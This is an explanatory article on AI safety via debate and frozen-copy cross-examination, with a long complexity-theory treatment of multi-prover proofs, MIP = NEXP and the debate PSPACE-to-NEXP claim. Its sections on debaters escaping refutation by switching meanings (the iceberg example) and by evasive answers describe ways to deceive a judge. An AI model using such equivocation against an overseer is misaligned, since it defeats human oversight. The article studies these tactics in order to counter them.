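# Cross-examining frozen copies of an AI debater: the fixed-oracle argument and the claim that it reaches NEXP

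## What is frozen-copy cross-examination, and what is it meant to fix?

Frozen-copy cross-examination is a rule that lets one AI debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier moment, which knows nothing that has happened since. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced the rule in *Writeup*, a 2020 report on experiments at OpenAI, as an addition to a training method called AI safety via debate. They had seen dishonest debaters escape refutation by changing what their words meant, and wanted a way to hold a debater to one meaning. They also made the mathematical claim that the rule greatly enlarges the set of questions debate can settle in principle.

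### Debate before a judge

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding outputs that people judge to be good, but this stops working when people can no longer tell which outputs are good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The finished paper rests on many small decisions, such as which statistics to calculate and which to report, and even an expert would struggle to check it by reading it.

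Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed helping the judge by adding an opponent. Two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's errors. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue, rather than a full list of the arguments about Alaska and Bali.

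The proposal depends on the conjecture that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regarded that as an empirical question, and researchers are still working on it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, a team at Google DeepMind trained language models on mathematics problems by having them argue before an AI judge.

### What a limited judge can settle

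To see how far the idea could reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They then asked which problems such a judge decides correctly when both debaters play as well as possible. The answer is a complexity class, a set of yes-or-no problems that need similar resources.

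The class P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone, such as whether a given number is prime. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that the judge can check. The usual example, which *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) also uses, is whether some assignment of values to the many true-or-false variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Finding such an assignment may take an enormous search, but an AI system that has found one can show it to the judge. For problems in NP, the judge therefore needs one honest helper and no debate.

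PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that debate settles all of them. One of their examples is counting the primes up to 2<sup>n</sup>. A computer could check the numbers one by one and remember only the running total, which takes little memory but exponential time. In a debate, Alice (by convention the debater who makes the claim) states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob, who looks for the flaw, says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after n splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

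This small game has completeness and soundness, the two properties that theorists ask of any debate protocol. Completeness means that a true claim wins if its author defends it honestly. If Alice's total is right and she is honest, her count is right at every split, and Bob has no error to point at. Soundness means that a false claim loses however its author defends it. If Alice's total is wrong, every split leaves a wrong half, and Bob can follow the error down to the last number. Many protocols allow a small probability that either property fails.

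Ordinary debate can only answer questions in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge reads a transcript of polynomial length, and, as Barnes and colleagues point out, a computer can work out who wins by trying the possible transcripts one after another, keeping only the current one in memory.

NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have an exponentially long proof that a computer can check in exponential time. One example uses a much larger version of the formula from the NP case, with 2<sup>n</sup> variables. Nobody writes this formula out; a small circuit lists its clauses on demand. Succinct 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes such a formula true. With n at 300, the assignment would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms, so Alice could show the judge only a tiny fraction of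 it. PSPACE lies inside NEXP, and most computer scientists believe that NEXP is strictly larger.

An oracle is a black box that answers questions. Li and colleagues, for instance, model human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no to each question. A fixed oracle is a table of answers completed before anyone asks a question. A printed telephone directory is fixed in this sense, because the number beside a name does not depend on which names the reader has already looked up. A clerk who remembers earlier enquiries and adjusts his replies is not a fixed oracle. The distinction matters for NEXP because such a table could hold an exponentially long proof, and a judge with little time could still look up single entries.

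The complexity classes measure how much the judge's own weakness limits the method. They are not forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Irving and colleagues called the classes analogies and did not expect trainable models to cover all of PSPACE, and Lechner and colleagues doubt that even a superhuman system would solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems.

### How a debater escapes through ambiguity

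In the second half of 2019, OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team, whose main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, tested debate with people playing the AI systems. The debates were about short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, before a judge who did not know the physics. The team wanted the judge to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

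Free-form argument went badly because dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. The team therefore imposed a structure close to the prime-counting game. Each debater supports a position with a few short claims, the next round deals with one disputed claim, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. Arguments were limited to 250 characters. Few concepts can be stated precisely at that length, and dishonest debaters found a new way to evade challenges.

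Suppose Alice wants the judge to accept a false conclusion Y. She asserts that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two readings: X<sub>1</sub>, which is true but does not imply Y, and X<sub>2</sub>, which implies Y but is false. If Bob attacks the truth of X, Alice says she meant X<sub>1</sub>. If he attacks the step from X to Y, she says she meant X<sub>2</sub>. Each defence holds up by itself, and a judge who concentrates on one dispute does not see the two defences together. This closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker advances a bold thesis and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

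The team met this in a problem about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because ice now takes up space below the waterline where there used to be air, but this does not raise the water. If "the iceberg" means the ice and air together, an increase in its displacement would raise the water, but there is no increase, because the iceberg weighs practically the same as before and so displaces the same total volume. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step was under attack.

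Asking "which do you mean?" is not enough, because the phrase has more than two possible meanings. Barnes and colleagues note that the displacement "due to" the iceberg might be the volume of ice under water or the volume that its weight pushes aside, that weight has two slightly different senses in physics, and that the iceberg displaces air as well as water. Each clarification uses up characters and introduces words that also need clarifying. The judge cannot simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will be ambiguous too. Bob could try to describe the switch to the judge, but this worked only sometimes.

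A formal version of the same problem shows why the team connected ambiguity with the limits of PSPACE. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the outcome of a very long computation, and the computer's state at any moment is too big to fit in the transcript, so she can only loosely describe the state at the halfway point. In the first round, Bob can still work out which half to attack. Exactly one halfway state follows from the known starting state, exactly one leads to the outcome she claims, and the two differ in at least one bit. He asks her for that bit and attacks the half that her answer makes false. After two moves, however, Alice may have described the start, midpoint and end of the disputed stretch only loosely. An exponential number of exact midpoints may then fit some reading of the start, and an exponential number may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. Bob always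 knew which half to attack in the prime-counting game, but here he can't find out with any polynomial number of ordinary questions, because Alice hasn't settled which states she is describing.

### The rule of 2020

Barnes's first idea was to make the debaters write down in advance every claim they might want to use. She told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that this was hopeless because an opponent could take the argument in far too many directions to prepare for. She discussed the problem with Christiano. As she remembers it, he mentioned it to Chelsea Voss, who had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and the suggestion came back to put the question to a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. This is impossible with a human witness but easy with a software model, because the developer can save its state and run it again from there.

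In the rules that Barnes and colleagues published, a debater may cross-examine in place of making an argument. With Bob as the examiner, it goes like this:

1. Bob chooses something that Alice wrote earlier: a claim, an objection, or an answer from a previous cross-examination.
2. The system makes a copy of Alice as she was directly after writing it. That moment is the freeze point.
3. Bob writes a question of at most 200 characters.
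4. The frozen copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. Bob may repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten, each time to a fresh copy.
6. He picks the answer he likes best, and the transcript shows the judge that question and answer and names the debater under examination.

The copies cannot communicate with one another, and the judge spends no time on the answers that Bob leaves out. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, stress what the copy does not know, namely which branch of the argument the debate went on to pursue. (Some later work uses the word "cross-examination" for something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the examiner accepts or disputes each step of a computation as the other side reports it, and nobody questions a copy.)

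In the iceberg example, Bob does not choose his line of attack until he has asked a copy of Alice, frozen just after she made her argument, whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy cannot tell which answer will help Alice later. If it says only the ice, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling water. If it says ice and air, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. Alice could have her copies answer at random, but Bob would then very probably get both answers by asking a few times, and he could show the judge whichever one contradicts what she is saying now.

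The prime-counting game is an even plainer example. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. She has counted 5 twice, which is hard to notice because "between" is ambiguous. When asked what "between 5 and 10" means, her copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. This makes the second count false, because only 7 qualifies. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have objected that the two ranges overlap, so their counts do not add up to the total.

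The rule is supposed to make a dishonest debater lose either way. If she commits from the start to every detail of her argument, Bob finds the false detail and steers the debate towards it. If she leaves details open, Bob catches her in a contradiction. The flaw in Barnes's first plan was that the debater had to write her commitments out. With frozen copies she doesn't have to, because Bob can question the copies to get only the few commitments he needs.

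Alice might also try to avoid a definite answer. For example, a copy could reply that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues argued that she then can't rely on the point, because Bob can show the judge her refusal as soon as she does. The rule seemed to help in their own trials, but they called their general argument "hand-wavy" and thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

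Barnes and Christiano were more confident about the formal model. They wrote that cross-examination "gives debate a boost from PSPACE to NEXP" and linked to a proof. Barnes told AXRP that if a problem is in NEXP and both debaters know the answer, their best strategy is to give the correct one. The result appealed to Barnes and Christiano because training could reward the right answer even when the argument for it was exponentially large, far too long for a person to read, as long as a person could understand each step. They acknowledged that the result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

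## Why are separated provers equivalent to one fixed oracle?

The NEXP claim treats a frozen copy of the debater as a fixed oracle. The theorem behind this idea is thirty years older than AI debate. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser (1988) proved that a weak verifier can settle exactly the same problems with either of two kinds of help. In the first, it questions several provers who cannot communicate with each other. In the second, it looks up entries in a fixed table that it has no reason to trust.

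A prover is a party with unlimited computing power who wants the verifier to accept a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The verifier is as limited as the judge in debate, but it can flip coins that the provers cannot see. Without Bob to look for flaws, the verifier has to find them by asking its own random questions.

### Why one prover is not a table

A prover claims to have coloured the corners A, B and C of a triangle red or blue so that the two ends of every side differ. This is false, because with only two colours, two of the three corners must match. The verifier picks a side at random and asks for the colour at one end, then the colour at the other.

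If the answers come from a table written in advance, each corner's color is fixed before the questioning starts. At least one of the three sides then has matching ends, and the verifier picks such a side with probability at least 1/3. A prover who answers in conversation is never caught, because it can fit later answers to earlier questions. It says "red" to the first question and "blue" to the second, whichever corners they concern.

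This seemingly slight difference creates a very large gap in power. Adi Shamir proved in December 1989 that a verifier with a single prover can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991) that a verifier with a fixed table can settle everything in NEXP.

### Suspects in separate rooms

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, introduced the version with several provers for cryptographic purposes. They wanted provers to convince a verifier of a statement without revealing anything else, and without assuming that some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. They compared the provers to two suspects with a joint alibi. The suspects may prepare their story together for as long as they like, but the police then question them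 in separate rooms, and they cannot predict the questions.

Let x be the input and n its length. There may be any number of provers up to some polynomial in n. Each prover is a function that takes the input and its own conversation with the verifier so far, and returns its next message. The provers may choose their functions together beforehand. MIP is the class of problems for which some verifier has these two properties:

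- Completeness: if the true answer is yes, there are provers who make the verifier accept with probability above 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>.
- Soundness: if the true answer is no, the verifier accepts with probability below 2<sup>−n</sup>, whatever the provers do.

Adding a second prover stops the trick with the triangle. The verifier asks prover 1 for the colours at both ends of a random side, then picks one of those two corners at random and asks prover 2 for its colour. Prover 2 is told only one corner, so its answers form a table with one colour per corner, and in that table some side has the same colour at both ends. The verifier picks such a side with probability at least 1/3. Prover 1 must then name two different colours, so at least one of them contradicts prover 2's table, and the verifier has an even chance of asking about that corner. The verifier therefore catches the pair with probability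 at least 1/6 per round, and the chance that they escape thirty rounds is below 0.5%.

Ben-Or and colleagues proved that two provers can do anything that any larger number can. They left open whether two provers can do more than one can.

A probabilistic oracle machine is a verifier that questions a table in place of the provers. As before, if the true answer is yes, some table makes the machine accept with probability above 1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>. If the true answer is no, every table leaves that probability below 2<sup>−n</sup>, so the machine never has to trust the table. In *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques*, Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues describe the oracle as memoryless, meaning that it gives the same answer to the same question whatever has passed between it and the verifier. All its answers could therefore be written down beforehand, so a memoryless oracle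 is the same as a fixed one.

### From provers to a table

Suppose that a verifier V can settle some problem by questioning separated provers. Fortnow and colleagues construct a machine M that runs V but looks every reply up in a table. They assume that each reply is a single bit, which loses nothing, because a prover can send a longer message one bit at a time. When V would send prover i its message in round j, M looks up the entry with the address

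(x, i, j, β<sub>i1</sub>, …, β<sub>ij</sub>),

where β<sub>i1</sub> to β<sub>ij</sub> are all the messages that V has sent to prover i up to that point. M keeps a record of the run, so it can always write the address out.

The address can omit prover i's own earlier replies, because they follow from the messages it received. It must also leave out the messages to other provers, because prover i never saw them. Otherwise, the table could contain answers coordinated in a way that separated provers cannot achieve.

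Completeness is immediate. If honest provers convince V, their replies fill the table, and M accepts with the same probability as V.

For soundness, suppose some table made M accept a false claim with probability 2<sup>−n</sup> or more. The provers could then agree on that table before the questioning. Each prover knows everything in the addresses of its own entries, so it could read its replies off the table. V would then accept the false claim as often as M does, which contradicts the soundness of V. The table needs no memory, because each question includes the relevant history.

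The equivalence applies to which claims a verifier can check, not to secrecy. Ben-Or and colleagues pointed out that a dishonest verifier could include an invented conversation history in a question. A prover who remembers the real conversation would notice, but a fixed oracle would return an answer that the verifier was never meant to get.

### From a table to provers

The opposite direction is harder, because the verifier has to make free agents behave like a table. Suppose that M settles a problem in at most n<sup>k</sup> steps, and so asks at most n<sup>k</sup> questions. Fortnow and colleagues replace the table with 4n<sup>k+1</sup> provers and give the verifier these instructions:

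1. Put the provers in a random order and keep the order secret.
2. Run M with a separate set of coin flips.
3. Whenever M asks the table a question, put it to the next n provers in the order, none of whom has had a question before.
4. If all n give the same answer, pass it to M. If they disagree, reject at once.
5. At the end, accept if M accepts.

The order must be random because, if the provers knew it, those at the front could prepare one table and those behind them another. In the triangle game, the first group would unanimously answer "red" and the second "blue". When the order is secret, no prover can tell whether its question is M's first or last.

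Honest provers all answer from the same good table. They never disagree, and the verifier accepts exactly as often as M would.

Now suppose that the claim is false and the provers use any strategies they like. Each prover receives at most one question, so it cannot adapt to earlier ones, and its strategy is its own fixed table of answers. The proof compares these tables with a majority oracle, which answers each question as more than half of the 4n<sup>k+1</sup> provers would, or arbitrarily if no answer has a majority. This oracle exists only in the proof, but it is also a fixed table, so it can convince M of the false claim only with tiny probability.

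One way the verifier can accept is if every group it questions gives the majority oracle's answer. The run is then the same as a run of M with that oracle, and M accepts with probability below 2<sup>−n</sup>.

Otherwise some group was unanimous for an answer that differs from the oracle's. Consider the first time this happens. All earlier answers matched the oracle, so the question at this point depends only on M's coin flips and not on which provers come next. The verifier has used at most a quarter of the provers, so more than 3n<sup>k+1</sup> remain. At most 2n<sup>k+1</sup> of them, half the original number, would give the deviant answer. The chance that all n members of the group come from this part is at most

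C(2n<sup>k+1</sup>, n) / C(3n<sup>k+1</sup>, n) ≤ (2/3)<sup>n</sup>,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This could happen at any of M's n<sup>k</sup> questions, so the total chance is at most n<sup>k</sup>(2/3)<sup>n</sup>. Adding the two ways together gives

2<sup>−n</sup> + n<sup>k</sup>(2/3)<sup>n</sup> < (n<sup>k</sup> + 1)(2/3)<sup>n</sup>.

With n = 20 and k = 1, there are 4 × 20<sup>2</sup> = 1,600 provers. M asks at most 20 questions and the verifier puts each to 20 provers, so it uses at most 400 of them. Even when it picks the last group, 1,220 provers remain, of whom at most 800 would give the deviant answer. The probability that the verifier accepts a false claim in one run is at most 21 × (2/3)<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.63%. If it runs the procedure three times and accepts only if all three runs accept, that probability falls to at most about one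 in four million, which is below the 2<sup>−20</sup> that the definition of MIP requires.

The argument allows the provers to disagree with one another on every question. If they are evenly split, twenty chosen at random will almost never agree, so the verifier will almost always reject. If nearly all of them give the same answer, a random group of twenty will almost never consist entirely of the few who don't. In both cases the provers gain almost nothing over the majority oracle, which gives the most common answer to each question.

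Babai and colleagues give a version with only two provers, which generalises the triangle game. The verifier asks prover 1 all of M's questions, then picks one at random and puts it to prover 2, which again acts as a table. To get a false claim accepted, prover 1 almost always has to depart from that table at least once, and with 20 questions the verifier has about a 1/20 chance of finding the discrepancy. One round is therefore weak evidence, but over 400 rounds the provers' chance of escaping detection falls to roughly one in a billion. The provers may talk to each other between rounds, since the chance of catching them in the next round is the same whatever has happened before.

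The rounds have to come one after another. In the 1988 version of their paper, Fortnow and colleagues also claimed that multi-prover proofs could be compressed into very few rounds by running many copies at the same time. They withdrew the claim in the 1994 journal version because they had wrongly assumed that simultaneous copies behave independently. Their counterexample is a small game. The verifier sends a random bit a to prover 1 and a random bit b to prover 2, and they reply with bits c and d. They win if exactly one of the statements "a or c is 1" and "b or d is 1" is true. They can win at most half the time. If two simultaneous copies were independent, the provers could win both with probability at most 1/4. But each prover sees its bits for both copies before replying. If each replies 0, 0 when both its bits are 0, and 1, 1 otherwise, they win both copies whenever exactly one of them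 has received two zeros, which happens with probability 3/8. Each prover can make each answer depend on both its questions, even with no information about the other prover. The proof of the equivalence avoids this problem by doing the runs one after another, with one question to each prover per run.

### Why MIP lies inside NEXP

The table that replaces the provers can serve as the exponentially long proof that a problem in NEXP requires.

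M runs for n<sup>k</sup> steps, so it cannot write a question longer than n<sup>k</sup> bits. There are 2<sup>n<sup>k</sup>+1</sup> − 1 questions up to that length. Fortnow and colleagues use a nondeterministic machine, one that may guess a proof and then check it, to guess a table of answers to all of them. M also flips at most n<sup>k</sup> coins, so the nondeterministic machine can run M with that table on each of the 2<sup>n<sup>k</sup></sup> possible sequences of flips, and it accepts if M accepts on more than half. If the claim is true, there is a table for which M accepts on nearly all the sequences. If the claim is false, M accepts on close to none of them, whichever table is guessed.

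For n = 20 and k = 1, the table has 2,097,151 entries and there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of flips. If the claim is true, some table makes M accept on at least 1,048,575 of those sequences, but if the claim is false, no table makes M accept on more than one.

Babai and colleagues remark that the argument which confines a single prover to PSPACE does not carry over. A computer can analyse a conversation with one prover by finding the best reply at each point separately, because each reply affects only the history it belongs to. But an entry in a table is used in many different runs of M. In the triangle, blue may be the best colour for corner B when the verifier checks one side and the worst when it checks another. The entries have to suit all the runs at once, and the obvious way to ensure this is to write out the whole table, which takes exponential memory.

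The proof shows only that every true claim has a good table, and finding one may be harder than checking it. There may also be many good tables, and honest provers must all use the same one. The best method Babai and colleagues knew was to compute the first good table in alphabetical order, which seems to require more computational power than NEXP.

### Why a random check needs an algebraic encoding

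The remaining step was to show that a verifier with a table can handle every problem in NEXP, which few people expected. Babai (1990), in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, recalls that even trying for strong results took considerable courage, because an earlier theorem had made interactive proofs look weak. Then Noam Nisan announced a surprisingly strong multi-prover proof by e-mail on 27 November 1989. Further e-mails announced Shamir's result for one prover on 26 December and the proof that MIP equals NEXP on 17 January 1990.

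The proof starts from Succinct 3SAT. Suppose the exponentially large formula has 2<sup>s</sup> variables, each with an s-bit label. The table A assigns each label 0 (false) or 1 (true). Each clause mentions three variables, so the verifier can check any one clause with three lookups.

Checking a random sample of clauses fails because a table can satisfy every clause except one. If there are 2<sup>300</sup> clauses, a verifier that checks a million of them has less than one chance in 10<sup>84</sup> of finding the bad one. The triangle game worked only because the fault affected at least one side in three. Babai and colleagues therefore ask for the table in an encoded form that spreads every fault over nearly the whole table.

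#### Spreading one entry over the table

The encoding is a polynomial. For labels of two bits it is

Ã(x, y) = A(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + A(0,1)(1 − x)y + A(1,0)x(1 − y) + A(1,1)xy.

When x and y are each 0 or 1, three of the four terms vanish and the formula returns the original entry. At other values of x and y, the result mixes all four entries. The polynomial is multilinear, which means it is a straight-line function of each variable when the others stay constant. Every table of zeros and ones has exactly one multilinear extension.

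Let x and y run from 0 to 9, so that the encoded table has 100 entries. Changing A(1,1) from 0 to 1 adds xy to the polynomial, which changes its value wherever x and y are both nonzero. Changing one of the four original entries therefore changes 81 of the 100 encoded entries. This fraction grows with a wider range of numbers. With 20-bit labels and numbers from 0 to 999, changing one of about a million original entries changes 98% of the encoded table.

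#### Turning all the clauses into one sum

The verifier also turns the clauses into polynomials, writing "not v" as 1 − v and "and" as multiplication. The clause "u or v or w" fails only when all three variables are 0, so the product (1 − u)(1 − v)(1 − w) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The circuit that lists the clauses becomes a polynomial in a similar way. The verifier then considers the sum of the squares of these products over the whole formula, plus extra terms that are zero only if every original table entry is 0 or 1. Squares cannot cancel, so the sum is zero exactly when the table satisfies every clause.

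The sum has exponentially many terms, too many for the verifier to add up. The verifier instead uses what is now called the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had invented a few weeks earlier. For example, suppose h(x, y) = x + y. Its values at the four points where x and y are 0 or 1 add up to 4, but a prover claims that they add up to 5.

The verifier asks for h(x, 0) + h(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The true answer is 2x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 instead of the claimed 5, so giving it would expose the prover. The prover has to give a false polynomial, such as 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 7. The prover is now committed to the claim that h(7, 0) + h(7, 1) is 22, when it is actually 15. Since 3x + 1 and 2x + 1 are equal only at x = 0, the prover's new claim would be true only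 if the verifier had picked 0. Another such round leaves a claim about h at a single point, such as h(7, 5), which the verifier computes itself.

In the prime-counting game, Bob had to know which half of the range contained the error. Here the verifier picks a random point instead, so it needs no opponent. In general, if h has m variables and degree at most d in each, and the verifier picks from N numbers, it accepts a false sum with probability at most dm/N.

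This guarantee depends on the polynomials having low degree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, but two arbitrary functions can agree almost everywhere. The polynomial for the clauses contains values from the table, so it has low degree only if the table does. Without the encoding, the prover could choose a false function that matches the true one at nearly every point the verifier might pick.

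#### Checking that the table is really encoded

A dishonest prover may fill the table with a function that is not multilinear. Babai and colleagues added a test for this, and analyzing it takes up the longest part of their proof. The verifier picks random lines through the table along which only one variable changes, looks up several random points on each, and checks that the values lie on a straight line, as they always do in a multilinear table.

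A table with a few wrong entries will usually pass as well, so the test shows only that the table agrees with some multilinear function at nearly every place. A line in the table is bad if its entries differ from every linear function in more than a fraction δ of its places. By Babai's bound, if fewer than a fraction ε of the lines in each direction are bad, a table with m variables differs from some multilinear function in at most a fraction 3m<sup>2</sup>(ε + δ + 1/N) of its places. With m = 20 and ε, δ and 1/N each equal to one in 100,000, that is 3.6%.

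The remaining errors rarely matter, because the verifier reads so little of the table. At the end of the sum-check it needs the value of h at one random point, which it gets by looking up three random entries. If few entries are wrong, it probably reads none of them, and the run goes as it would have with the correct multilinear function. That function, restricted to labels of zeros and ones, must then satisfy every clause, because otherwise the verifier would very likely have rejected.

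Both the line test and the last three lookups assume that the table was complete before the questions started. A single prover, answering as it goes, could recognise each line, give values that pass the test, and then invent the last three values to fit its earlier false answers. The 1988 theorem lets the verifier hold separated provers to a fixed table. In the finished protocol, prover 1 conducts the sum-check and answers the table questions, and the verifier repeats one of the table questions to prover 2.

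Together with the upper bound, this gives MIP = NEXP. (Fortnow and colleagues showed that the equality can fail if all parties also have access to an arbitrary black box.) NEXP is known to be larger than NP, so several provers and a verifier that flips coins can establish claims that have no short written proof. Whether they can establish more than a single prover can depends on whether NEXP is larger than PSPACE, which nobody has proved.

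Later work usually describes the table as a very long written proof, of which the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen places. This is called a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. PCP(r, q) is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a proof that a verifier can check with r coin flips while reading q bits. NEXP consists of the problems for which a polynomial number of flips and bits is enough. Feige and colleagues adapted the method to the shorter proofs of NP problems, where slightly more than log n flips and bits suffice. Arora, Lund and others then reduced the number of bits read for NP to a constant, regardless of the proof's length.

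## How does a frozen copy take debate from PSPACE to NEXP?

A frozen copy of Alice can hold answers to exponentially many questions, and she cannot revise them after Bob chooses what to challenge. Without copies, all her commitments have to fit in the transcript. This difference takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The proof is much shorter than the one for separated provers, because Bob can point to an error that a verifier working alone would have to find with random questions.

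### Why written debate stops at PSPACE

Consider a debate with a transcript of L bits and a fixed rule for who writes each bit. For any partial transcript t, let W(t) be 1 if Alice can force a win from that point and 0 if Bob can. When the transcript is complete, W(t) is the judge's verdict. Before that,

- W(t) = max(W(t0), W(t1)) if Alice writes the next bit,
- W(t) = min(W(t0), W(t1)) if Bob writes the next bit,

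where t0 and t1 are t followed by a 0 or a 1. Alice picks whichever bit is better for her, and Bob picks whichever is worse for her.

A computer can find the winner by backtracking. It follows one transcript to the end, runs the judge on it and notes the verdict. Then it goes back one bit, tries the other value, and combines the two results by the rule above. With 1,000 bits there are 2<sup>1000</sup> transcripts, so the search would never finish in practice, but PSPACE limits only memory. At any moment the computer stores the current transcript, one result for each of its bits, and whatever the judge needs for its calculation. All of this fits in polynomial memory.

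With frozen copies, this search fails for the same reason it fails for a verifier with a table. A copy that answers "0" about variable 7 in one branch answers "0" in every branch, so the computer cannot choose the best answer for each branch separately.

### Checking one gate out of a million

One might try to get around the limit by using a very long transcript and having the judge read only a small part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the input and the transcript to decide the function's value correctly, when two debaters with unlimited computing power argue about it.

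Their main tool is a written form of cross-examination that involves no copies. Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then accepts her account or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, the value that Alice gave for it, and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this takes

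log<sub>2</sub> s + 3 bits.

For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate Bob names and three more to check it. If Alice is honest, Bob has no faulty gate to name. If she claims the wrong output, at least one gate must be faulty, because the output would be correct if every gate were.

The same paper gives another method, in which the debaters start at the output gate and work back towards the input. At each gate, one of them picks the input wire that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge can look up. The judge has to read the whole path, and its length is one bit more than the circuit's depth. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, that is 1,001 bits, compared with about 23 when Alice writes out every gate.

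Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the trick to the judge. After any ordinary debate, Alice can write out the calculation that the judge would have made, and Bob can name a faulty step in it. The judge therefore needs only a number of lookups proportional to log n for any problem in PSPACE, where n is the length of the input. Few problems can be judged with fewer. A judge that makes 20 lookups can reach at most 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 places over all possible runs, since each bit it reads can send it to one of two next places. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach all n bits, which takes at least about log<sub>2</sub> n lookups. Letting the judge flip coins reduces this minimum by no more than about three lookups.

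The exact number of lookups matters to circuit theorists because proving that some problem in NP needs log<sub>2</sub> n + 6 of them would show that its circuits need at least 8n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best lower bound of this kind at about 5n.

The counting argument also shows why short reading does not extend what written debate can settle. A judge with a·log<sub>2</sub> n lookups can reach fewer than n<sup>a</sup> places, so the debaters can leave out every round that it could never read, which leaves an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Such a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the length of the input.

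*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had earlier used the written form so that an honest debater would need only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. When the debaters split a computation into halves, the judge has to read complete states, so the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. The judge avoids this extra work when Alice writes out every step and Bob names one. The paper's definition of cross-examination lets the debaters and the judge question independent copies of either side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer could get such a copy by running the same language model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context.

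A long enough transcript could in principle hold any proof. Alice can write out a million gates, but a NEXP problem might require 2<sup>300</sup> entries. A frozen copy lets her commit to those entries without writing them down.

### A table that nobody writes down

An instance of Succinct 3SAT is a small circuit that describes a 3SAT formula, whose variables here have s-bit labels. Given a clause's number, the circuit returns the labels of the clause's three variables and indicates which are negated. Alice says that the formula has a satisfying assignment, and Bob denies it.

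Two assumptions keep the proof simple. Alice's copies are deterministic, meaning that copies from the same freeze point always give the same answer to the same question. And Bob knows what they would answer, however he came to know it. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice claims that the formula can be satisfied. The system freezes her at this point.
2. Bob names the number j of a clause.
3. The judge runs the circuit on j and obtains the three variables.
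4. The judge asks three fresh copies of Alice for one value each: "What is the value of variable v?"
5. Alice wins if the three values make the clause true. She loses if they make it false, or if a copy answers anything other than 0 or 1.

Under the 2020 rules, Bob would ask these questions and show the judge the answers. If the copies are deterministic, it doesn't matter who asks, because Bob can't choose among different answers to the same question.

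**Completeness.** Suppose the formula can be satisfied. Before the freeze point, Alice chooses a satisfying assignment, such as the first in alphabetical order, and each copy answers from it. Every clause is true under that assignment, so Alice wins whichever clause Bob names.

**Soundness.** Suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula. Whatever Alice's strategy, her copies give a fixed answer for each variable, and these answers form a table A with 2<sup>s</sup> entries. A must make at least one clause false. Bob knows A, so he names such a clause. The copies do not know which clause he has named, so each returns its entry in A. The judge finds the clause false, and Alice loses.

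With best play, then, Alice wins exactly when

there is a table A such that, for every j, clause j is true under A.

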